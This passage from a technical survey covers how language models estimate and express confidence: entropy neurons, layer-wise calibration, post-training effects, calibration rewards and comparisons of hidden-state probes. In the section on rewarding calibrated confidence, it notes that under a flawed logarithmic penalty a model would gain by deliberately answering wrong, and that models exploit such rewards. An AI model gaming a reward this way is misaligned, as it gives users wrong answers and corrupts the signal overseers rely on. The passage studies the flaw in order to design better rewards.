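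Raising $a$ adds almost nothing to the numerator but increases $s$, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Halving the logits from their values at $a = 0$ requires $a^2 = 3\lVert r\rVert^2$.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron at its average value, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with $s$ held constant. Holding $s$ constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, at sizes of up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons in the last layer that shift the output towards or away from each token's general frequency, which can change the order of the tokens.

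In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also confirm the role of normalisation. When they removed it from GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with some further training, the entropy neurons became inactive. The largest model's prediction loss rose by only about 0.03. Entropy neurons therefore don't seem essential for good predictions in models of this size, though other components may have learned to perform the same function during the further training.

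Entropy neurons also seem to affect more than the sharpness of the output distribution. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that disabling them changed whether models answered from the prompt or from memory, and did so more than disabling random sets of neurons.

Scaling the logits preserves the order of tokens within one prediction, as in the three-token example, but it can change the order of confidence estimates across questions. This affects AUROC, which compares answers to different questions, because the scaling can differ from one question to the next. Suppose P(True) has log-odds of 2 for the answer to one question and 1.5 for the answer to another. If the model halves only the first question's logits, the log-odds become 1 and 1.5, and the order of the two answers reverses. Scaling can therefore improve or worsen discrimination as well as calibration. A trained head can instead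 read the component along $v$ directly and give it any weight.

### Calibration from layer to layer

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to track accuracy and calibration through the network as models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In Phi-2, a small open model, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. Expected calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell partway back over the last three layers. Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed a similar pattern.

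The researchers averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the residual stream, then added a little more of this average to the stream. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell without harming accuracy, and a direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects. But the same direction did not work in Mistral or Llama 2, and it did not lie mainly in the directions the unembedding ignores. Entropy neurons write mainly to those ignored directions, so they probably don't fully explain the late correction.

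The overconfidence around layer 28 may partly come from the logit lens, which is less reliable before the last layer. The experiments also cover only one-letter answers. On reasoning questions, accuracy rose gradually, which made a separate correction phase hard to identify.

EAGLE improved calibration by reducing what the last layers add, which seems to conflict with these results. But Joshi and colleagues studied the probabilities of the answer letters, while EAGLE uses the model's rating of a finished answer. The last layers could correct overconfidence in the first case and add to it in the second, so neither result shows whether late layers help in general.

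Confident and uncertain answers also don't seem to develop in visibly different ways across the network's layers. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tracks the probability of the final answer's tokens from layer to layer, using a version of the logit lens adjusted for each layer. Across five models and 12 datasets, this probability changed in largely the same way for certain and uncertain outputs.

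### What post-training does to output confidence

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training, which turns it into an assistant, usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by training on people's preferences or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration in more than 650 experiments, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, even the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated and were typically overconfident.

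One explanation for why base models can be calibrated starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its preferred answer for a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, the average cross-entropy is 0.696, and lowering the confidence to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. Preference training and reinforcement learning minimise other losses, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

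Three versions of a Mistral 7B model support the explanation. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with the same loss, were better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences. The condition about predicting the answer also matters. When base models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

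The type of post-training can reverse the confidence signal. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares the average token confidence of right and wrong reasoning traces. In a Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning, the right traces had higher confidence throughout most of the reasoning. In a version trained by on-policy distillation, where a model learns from a teacher's judgement of text the model itself generated, confidence in the wrong traces rose late in the reasoning and overtook confidence in the right ones. The chat format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

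Post-training seems to change the internal signal less than it changes the output. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its post-trained versions. Probes trained on the base model to recognise true statements worked almost as well on the chat version as probes trained on the chat version, with accuracy differing by less than four points on each of six datasets. The entropy neurons were also largely the same and had similar weights, so changes to those weights are unlikely to have caused the shift in confidence, although the neurons could still fire more or less strongly than before.

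#### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the squared error:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2 .$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a probability of $q = p$, where the reward equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating $p$ for that answer.

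Some penalties with a calibrated optimum lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns at most $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$ on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states a confidence of 0. The model would then earn more by deliberately answering wrong than by giving the answer that might be correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

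Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other datasets. The middle three rows below all come from one model trained only on correctness.

| Training and estimate | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
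| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, linear head on the final hidden state | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness and calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness got 63% of HotpotQA questions right. Its ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would have scored by stating 100% confidence every time. Its apparent improvement over the base model's ECE therefore comes from higher accuracy rather than better judgement. The trained model's answer-token probabilities still distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, so training hadn't removed all useful information from the output.

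The calibration reward made stated confidence useful and barely reduced accuracy, which was 62.1%. However, the ECE on the other datasets was still large, at 0.21. The linear head's ranking was barely better than chance. Such heads have worked much better elsewhere, so this result may be due as much to how the researchers summarised the answer for the head as to what the final layer contained.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for what such training changes inside the model. Their reward is $2q - q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for an incorrect one, which is the same formula written differently. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to distinguish right answers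 from wrong ones as well as to be less confident overall.

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens and found that right and wrong answers both ended at high confidence before training. After training, the late layers shifted many wrong answers towards low confidence, while the overall geometry of the model's representations changed little. They conclude that the signal was already present before training, and that training improved how the model translates it into a stated number. The evidence fits this account, though a probe on the original model's activations would test it more directly.

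Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that trained models that wrote their confidence as text used only a handful of different numbers, so many right and wrong answers received the same confidence. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and computes the confidence from their logits in the same way as P(True), but training gives the two tokens their meaning. Because the model computes the number instead of sampling it, gradient descent can directly minimize its squared error. The training target mixes the correctness of the particular answer with the success rate of all sampled answers to the question, so the result falls between an after-answer and a before-answer estimate.

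In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use as the teacher a linear probe that reads the activations between a model's reasoning and its answer. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than the stated confidence's. Some of the difference arises because the probe, unlike the stated confidence, was trained on graded answers to 10,000 trivia questions. The probe worked best 60–65% of the way up the network, and on new datasets its performance declined towards the output layers.

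Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence stated in the model's own reasoning traces with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the base version on the edited text. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other datasets. They also tried labelling each trace with the share of sampled answers that were correct. This share was a better estimate of the model's accuracy, but training on it produced a less calibrated model. They suggest that the share varies in ways the hidden state doesn't encode, so the model can only memorise that part of the label.

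## Comparisons of output-layer and internal estimates on equal terms

The AUROCs in the previous sections come from different models, questions and labels, so a higher number for one method doesn't show that it is better. A fairer comparison scores every method on the same answers with the same labels. In such comparisons from 2026, trained readers of hidden states usually score higher than the other methods. But their lead depends on how much training the other methods get, and sometimes on clues in the wording of the test data.

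### Questions answered from memory

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, recorded four kinds of signal while Qwen3.5-9B answered questions: the hidden states at layer 17, statistics of the token probabilities, what each layer adds to the residual stream, and how attention spreads between question and answer. A larger Qwen model graded each answer under three sets of instructions, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed. They also graded 100 answers by hand and agreed with these labels on 98.

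They then trained a small network on each of the 15 possible combinations of signals, using 30,000 questions that require combining several facts. Their final detector, BEATRICE, merges three of these networks. The table gives AUROCs for answers generated without source text. The multi-fact test questions come from the same datasets as the training questions, but no training data came from Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

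| Estimate | Multi-fact questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE (fused signals) | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The other three signals, without hidden states | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.921 |
| SAPLMA | 0.795 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| LLM-Check | 0.747 | 0.686 | 0.687 |

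SelfCheckGPT samples ten more answers and checks whether they contradict the first one. Bayesian semantic entropy estimates how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. LLM-Check combines several scores that need no training. One of these, the entropy of the token probabilities, reached 0.716 by itself on the multi-fact questions.

The gap between hidden states (0.834) and LLM-Check (0.747) does not by itself show an advantage of hidden states, because only the first score comes from a trained network. The trained network without hidden states scored 0.832, so training and the extra signals together close almost the whole gap on familiar questions. Hidden states keep a lead of 0.03 to 0.04 on the two new datasets, but this is not a comparison with the output layer alone, because the network without hidden states also uses attention and contributions from every layer.

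The way a detector processed hidden states mattered more than adding other signals. In this comparison, SAPLMA, a trained probe, averages the hidden states over tokens, while Liu and colleagues' network detects patterns across all the tokens of the question and answer. Using this network instead of averaging raised AUROC by 0.039 on the multi-fact questions, compared with 0.005 from fusing in the other signals. Ghasemabadi and Niu saw a similar benefit when Gnosis used every position instead of one.

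Liu and colleagues also counted how often one signal is right where another is wrong. The weaker signals correctly classified a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong, which is no better than random guessing. The researchers set each detector to flag as many answers as were wrong, so half of its mistakes are misses and half are false alarms. A detector that flags a random fraction $f$ of the answers would correct a share $f$ of the misses and $1-f$ of the false alarms, which averages to one half. The gain from fusion, 0.019 on Natural Questions and 0.015 on TriviaQA, is better evidence that the signals complement each other.

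#### When repeated sampling wins, and when it fails

Repeated sampling beat BEATRICE on TriviaQA, by 0.921 to 0.874. Qwen answered 71% of these questions correctly, the highest rate on any of the datasets, and when a model usually answers correctly, agreement between its samples is good evidence that an answer is right. Sampling requires generating ten more answers per question. On Natural Questions, the difference between BEATRICE and the best sampling method was not statistically significant.

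On the multi-fact questions, sampling methods scored far below chance with a second model, Gemma 4 E4B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.339 and SelfCheckGPT 0.199, while SAPLMA reached 0.929. Gemma often repeated the same refusal or the same wrong short answer, and methods based on agreement rank such repeated responses highest.

The labels contribute to this result because the grading instructions count "I don't know" as incorrect. A trained probe can gain AUROC just by recognising refusals, which are visible in the text. SAPLMA's 0.929 probably overstates how well it separates correct from incorrect answers among the questions Gemma tried to answer.

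### Clues in the wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one, so a detector can infer the right label from differences in phrasing.

To measure this problem, they built a control that never sees the model. It turns each answer into a vector of word counts, with more weight on rare words (a standard method called TF-IDF), and computes

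$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{false}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{correct}})\big),$$

the similarity between the false answer and the correct one. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of question-answering examples. It also reached 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A working detector wouldn't have the correct answer to compare with, so the control is a test of the dataset and not a usable alternative.

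A high score on HaluEval is weak evidence of what a model knows. DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers, scored 0.96 on it. When they repeated the test with responses that Llama generated freely, the probe scored 0.62, losing about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

#### Can a text reader match the hidden states?

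Text can predict correctness even when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a text model with 110 million parameters to judge Qwen's answers from the question and answer alone. It scored 0.831 on the multi-fact questions, almost the same as BEATRICE's 0.839 and better than SAPLMA. On TriviaQA it scored 0.765, compared with BEATRICE's 0.874. The model had apparently learned which kinds of questions and answers were associated with errors in its training data, and this helped less on new data.

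Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared text readers and hidden states before the model had stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Every method had access to the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then. The probe read layers 24, 36 and 47 (the end of each pass) on all four passes.

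The model sometimes gave more than one answer in a response, so the labels depend on which one counts. The table gives AUROCs for both choices.

| Estimate from the first 48 tokens | Grading the last answer | Grading the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading text | 0.552 | 0.617 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, reading text | 0.770 | 0.523 |
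| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.777 |

The hidden states contain a signal that is almost entirely absent from the token probabilities. It is harder to tell from this table whether the text also contains it, because DeBERTa's score varies from the best to near chance. The test set had only 45 wrong answers under the first grading rule and 29 under the second, so a few labels can change a score a lot. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, graded by the first answer, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe (0.701 against 0.683).

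Puzzle difficulty explains part of the signal. On the second set, a baseline using token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of steps in its proof, scored 0.681. Adding hidden states raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

Kirin held difficulty constant by comparing a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right one a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%, so the probe had learned more than which puzzles are hard. However, DeBERTa got 72% and a simple word-frequency classifier 75%, so the text contained this information as well. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of those where the wrong response would state its answer first, but in only 52% of the others. Both the probe and the text classifiers may therefore mostly have detected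 when the model was reaching a conclusion quickly.

This within-puzzle result may not extend beyond the one model and task that produced it. On GSM8K the probe was correct on 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance, and a test on a related model was also inconclusive.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Text readers do nearly as well as hidden states when the training and test questions are similar, as they were in all of Kirin's tests. In the Qwen experiments, hidden states did better mainly on new datasets.

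Kirin also found that, once the model had finished four responses, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how often those responses agreed, their length and their token probabilities. The probe therefore isn't much help to a system that samples several responses anyway.

Labels can also be wrong in a way that favours some estimators. Kirin originally limited GSM8K solutions to 224 tokens, and 61% of them counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the gradable solutions were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions cut off by the limit, so an estimator could score well on those labels by predicting which solutions would be long.

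### Answers that rely on a source

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's other two datasets are HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, and RAGTruth, which contains responses based on retrieved documents. Experts checked the RAGTruth responses against those documents. Neither dataset puts the correct answer next to a false one. The table shows AUROCs for some of the methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

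| Method | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (trained probe) | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI (trained probe, several samples) | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance over ten samples (trained) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM (trained probe, special prompt) | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Classifier on token-probability statistics | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.52 |
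| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-only control | 0.77 | n/a |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scores don't fully support two of their conclusions. They conclude that only supervised probes on upper layers succeed on HaluBench, but HaMI, activation variance and PRISM also did well there, although they too learn from labelled examples. They also conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but activation variance scored 0.78 and PRISM 0.39. If the 0.78 is right, RAGTruth is difficult for most methods but not all.

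The text-only control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so some of the labels there can also be predicted from wording alone. The two best probes beat it by 0.14, still a substantial margin. They also did well on the other models, averaging an AUROC of 0.88 over all 12, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT.

Supervision again explains part of the difference between kinds of signal. The average log-probability scored 0.56 on HaluBench, but a classifier that also used the minimum, variance and trend of the log-probabilities over the response scored 0.76. Comparing a trained probe with the average alone would therefore make token probabilities look much less informative than they are. However, the control scored 0.77, so some of the classifier's gain could come from wording.

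SelfCheckGPT's 0.54 is well below the 0.80 to 0.90 it achieved when Qwen answered from memory. One likely reason is the source text. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen relevant passages, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell to 0.699 on the multi-fact questions and 0.511 on Natural Questions. If a passage is misleading, the model may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

The sampling settings may also have contributed. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's technical notes give a temperature of 0 for all text generation. If that applied to SelfCheckGPT's ten samples, they were identical, and there was no disagreement for the method to measure. But activation variance also needs samples that differ, and its good scores suggest that at least some of the sampling was random.

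#### Faithful answers and correct answers

RAGTruth's labels record faithfulness, which is whether the documents support the response, rather than correctness. If a retrieved page gives the wrong year for a battle, a response that repeats the error counts as faithful, and one that gives the right year from memory counts as unfaithful. Near-chance scores on RAGTruth therefore don't show that hidden states lack information about correctness.

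This difference matters when retrieval works badly. On Natural Questions, adding a passage lowered Qwen's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and 45% of its wrong answers appeared word for word in the passage. Liu and colleagues found that the attention signal mostly responds to whether the passage contains the answer verbatim. When a wrong answer appeared in the passage, every decision the attention signal changed became wrong.

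Detectors built to measure faithfulness can also look weaker than they are when they are scored against correctness labels. With passages in the prompt, two such detectors, ReDeEP and LUMINA, scored 0.664 and 0.596 on Qwen's multi-fact answers, while SAPLMA scored 0.892. This mismatch can't fully explain the low scores, though, because ReDeEP and LUMINA scored 0.922 and 0.879 on Gemma.

### How complex a probe needs to be

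Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that a simple linear probe performs nearly as well as a more elaborate one. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on texts from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogue set and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on source documents. The correct and false responses came from these datasets rather than from the models. Each probe read the hidden state at the last token.

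The researchers started with the difference between the average hidden states of false and correct texts, $\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}$. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the same direction, with the opposite sign, before the answer. Projecting each hidden state onto $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while logistic regression on the full hidden state gave 0.952.

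Most of the difference comes from the way hidden states vary within each group. If they vary a lot along $\delta$ for reasons unrelated to correctness, a tilted direction separates the groups better. Fisher's linear discriminant finds this direction by computing

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. With a stabilised estimate of $\Sigma$, AUROC rose to 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap without any non-linear structure.

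Lee and colleagues also removed $\delta$ from the hidden states, and AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the direction is necessary, but for logistic regression the result follows from algebra. Let $y_i$ be the label of example $i$ and $p$ the share of false examples. When the weights are zero and the classifier always predicts $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

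$$\sum_i (p - y_i)\,h_i .$$

When both groups have the same average, the gradient of the loss is zero at zero weights. The loss is convex, so zero weights are the best solution, and the classifier ignores its input. The same would happen with any two groups of vectors that share an average.

Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one is a better test of whether a simple probe is enough. A small neural network using the same vectors scored within 0.002 of logistic regression for every combination of model and dataset. Eleven more complicated designs scored 0.680 to 0.890 on the same task. Part of the simple probe's success came from a strong penalty on large weights. Strengthening this penalty raised the AUROC of one last-layer probe from 0.889 to 0.921, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a new design look better than it is.

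The gain from Liu and colleagues' larger network is consistent with this, because a linear probe may be enough for one vector even if a larger network can help with many.

The very high scores need some caution. Lee and colleagues ruled out text length as the explanation, since length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61, but they did not run a word-overlap control. Their TruthfulQA data has 4,135 examples from a benchmark of 817 questions, so most questions appear several times. They balanced their training and test splits by label but do not say whether they kept all answers to a question in the same split. Kirin reports that this kind of overlap between splits inflated results in an earlier paper on a looped model. Such overlap may help explain why logistic regression reached 0.940 on TruthfulQA in Lee and colleagues' study, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version of SAPLMA reached only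 0.751 with a much larger model.

These results did not carry over to self-evaluation in a small test with Qwen2.5-7B. On answers the model had generated, the direction $\delta$ from the supplied TruthfulQA texts had an AUROC of 0.477, close to the chance level of 0.5. The directions for the supplied texts and the model's own answers were nearly perpendicular.

### The same probe on the last layer and a middle layer

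Lee and colleagues provide the cleanest test of whether estimates from the last layer are worse than those from other layers. They trained the same logistic regression on the same texts and changed only the layer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
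| Best | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The fairest comparison is between the last layer and the middle one, because both are fixed in advance. The middle layer was better on all three datasets, by 0.023 on average. Choosing the best layer added another 0.011. The last layer also did worse in chat versions of the models, where a small neural network scored 0.908 on the last layer and 0.950 on the best one.

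This difference is real but modest, and it comes from judging supplied text. The evidence on models' own answers is less complete. Liu and colleagues compared layers on Qwen's answers and chose layer 17 because it did best on validation data, but report test results only for that layer. Li and Zhu, like Azaria and Mitchell, found little disadvantage for the last layer in tests on model-written text.

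Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested single layers only up to 85% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluBench, AUROC rose steadily from 0.741 at 20% depth to 0.862 at 60% and 0.898 at 85%. On TruthfulQA, it peaked at 0.718 at 80% depth and fell slightly to 0.711 at 85%. The signal was much stronger in the upper layers than in the lower ones, but the results don't show what happens in the last few layers, where a decline would be most likely.

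They also disagree with Lee and colleagues about the best depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers were 12 to 14 out of 32, around 40% of the way up. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a layer at 40% was clearly worse than one at 80%. The experiments differ in model size, in datasets and in whether the probe reads the last token or an average over the response, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A layer that works well for one model and task may work poorly for another.

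In Ouro, probe accuracy depended more on the number of passes than on the layer. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers from public datasets, where chance was 28%. A probe on layer 8 was right 40% of the time after one pass, 56% after two and 63% after three. A probe on the last layer was right 61% of the time after the fourth pass, so by then probing an early layer worked as well as probing the last one.

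## Does the estimate describe the model or the question?

A head trained on one model's right and wrong answers could reach a good AUROC just by learning which questions are hard for models in general. It would then be measuring the question's difficulty, and another model reading the same question could predict the first model's correctness just as well. Alternatively, the head could be using privileged knowledge, which is information about a model's correctness that is present in its own activations but not in those of another model reading the same text.

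A model's confidence estimate may have little to describe that is specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how well 12 model configurations, including frontier models such as GPT-5.5, did on different subjects. A model's results correlated at 0.83 with the average of the other models' results, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. These figures are for whole subjects, and models differ more on individual questions.

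### What the question alone predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict Llama-3-8B's correctness without using Llama. A sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters turned each question into a vector, and a small network learned from these vectors which questions Llama would get right. The network's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets.

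Such a predictor can use several shortcuts. Llama is good at some topics and poor at others, and a question with two possible answers is easier to guess than an open one. The predictor can also use mistakes in the answer key. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as wrong, and the predictor can learn to predict errors on similar questions.

Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts. They split the data so that no test topic appeared in training, and they also dropped the two-option questions from one dataset, Mintaka. The table compares the encoder's AUROC with that of a probe on Llama's hidden state just before the answer. The Explain dataset contains questions with long answers.

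| Test set | Question encoder | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no two-option questions | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 |

Much of the probe's original score therefore came from shortcuts. When the topics were new, its lead over the encoder doubled on ParaRel, hardly changed on Mintaka and fell by more than half on Explain. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the model's self-awareness. But an encoder this small probably misses things about a question that an 8-billion-parameter model detects, so part of the lead may still come from information about the question.

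Token probabilities lost less performance than the probe did. When the researchers told Llama to answer in one word, the probabilities at the first answer token gave an AUROC of 0.692 on the original ParaRel, far below the probe's. On new topics they reached 0.731, slightly above the probe's. They also beat the probe on the stricter version of Mintaka, but not on Explain. A single confidence number can hold little information about a question's topic, which may be why token probabilities lost less.

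The result also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes of the hidden state with the best of four baselines that used only the question's text and labels such as its expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, on a set of 784 questions, the probes predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points more accurately than the baseline, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on balanced samples of two other question sets, the probes' advantage was 21 to 25 points. Qwen's gains on those two sets were less than half as large.

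Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the result by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Llama 3's post-training taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and that the Qwen3 report describes nothing similar. Such training could plausibly strengthen a signal about the model's own knowledge, but nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without it.

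### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tested the difficulty explanation in 2022 with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B. The models had the same architecture, but one had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to estimate P(IK) from its own results on TriviaQA, then looked at the test questions that only one of them answered correctly.

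| Test questions | Mean estimate from A | Mean estimate from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A answered correctly (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B answered correctly (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident, on average, on the group of questions it could answer itself. The differences are small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, but they go in opposite directions. If both estimates measured the same difficulty, both models would give the higher average to the same group, so the estimates contain something specific to each model.

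An estimator could capture something about its own model without privileged access to it. Each estimator was trained on its own model's record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned that the model is good at geography and bad at opera, as could anyone else with that record.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained A to predict B's record and B to predict A's. The AUROC for predicting A's record was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's record, it was 0.872 when they started from B and 0.846 when they started from A.

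These mixed results have a simple possible explanation. Suppose a model gains $h$ from predicting its own record, and B is a better starting point than A by $g$ whatever the record. On A's record the two effects oppose each other, and on B's record they add up:

$$h - g \approx 0, \qquad h + g \approx 0.026.$$

Both effects would then be about 0.013. But the numbers fit equally well if B has some access to its own knowledge and A has none, and two models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

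### One model predicting another

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with larger and more varied models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether each model would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

These two figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly and a predictor that always replied "correct" would do just as well. The AUROCs are more informative. At predicting whether Llama's answers were correct, Llama scored 0.747 and Qwen 0.753. For Qwen's answers, Qwen scored 0.763 and Llama 0.732. Xiao, Patil and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness.

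Averaging the two directions cancels any general difference in strength between the predictors, as in the calculation for A and B. The table shows these averages for each pair with published AUROCs. "Own" is the average when each model predicts itself, and "swapped" is the average when each predicts the other.

| Pair | Question only, own | Question only, swapped | With answer, own | With answer, swapped |
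|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | 0.868 | 0.855 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.738 | 0.733 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.830 |

Before the answer, models predict themselves slightly better in all four pairs, by 0.005 to 0.013 AUROC. Each difference is about the size of the sampling error of a single AUROC on roughly 3,500 test questions, so none means much by itself. But all four are in the same direction, which is mild evidence of a small advantage.

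The advantage reverses once the predictor sees the answer. Models judge their own answers slightly less accurately than their general strength would suggest, which fits the earlier suggestion that a model finds its own mistakes plausible. Xiao, Patil and colleagues saw something similar in a test of five models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, but its AUROC was lower on itself (0.794) than on the other four (0.819 to 0.844).

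### Learning from other models' records

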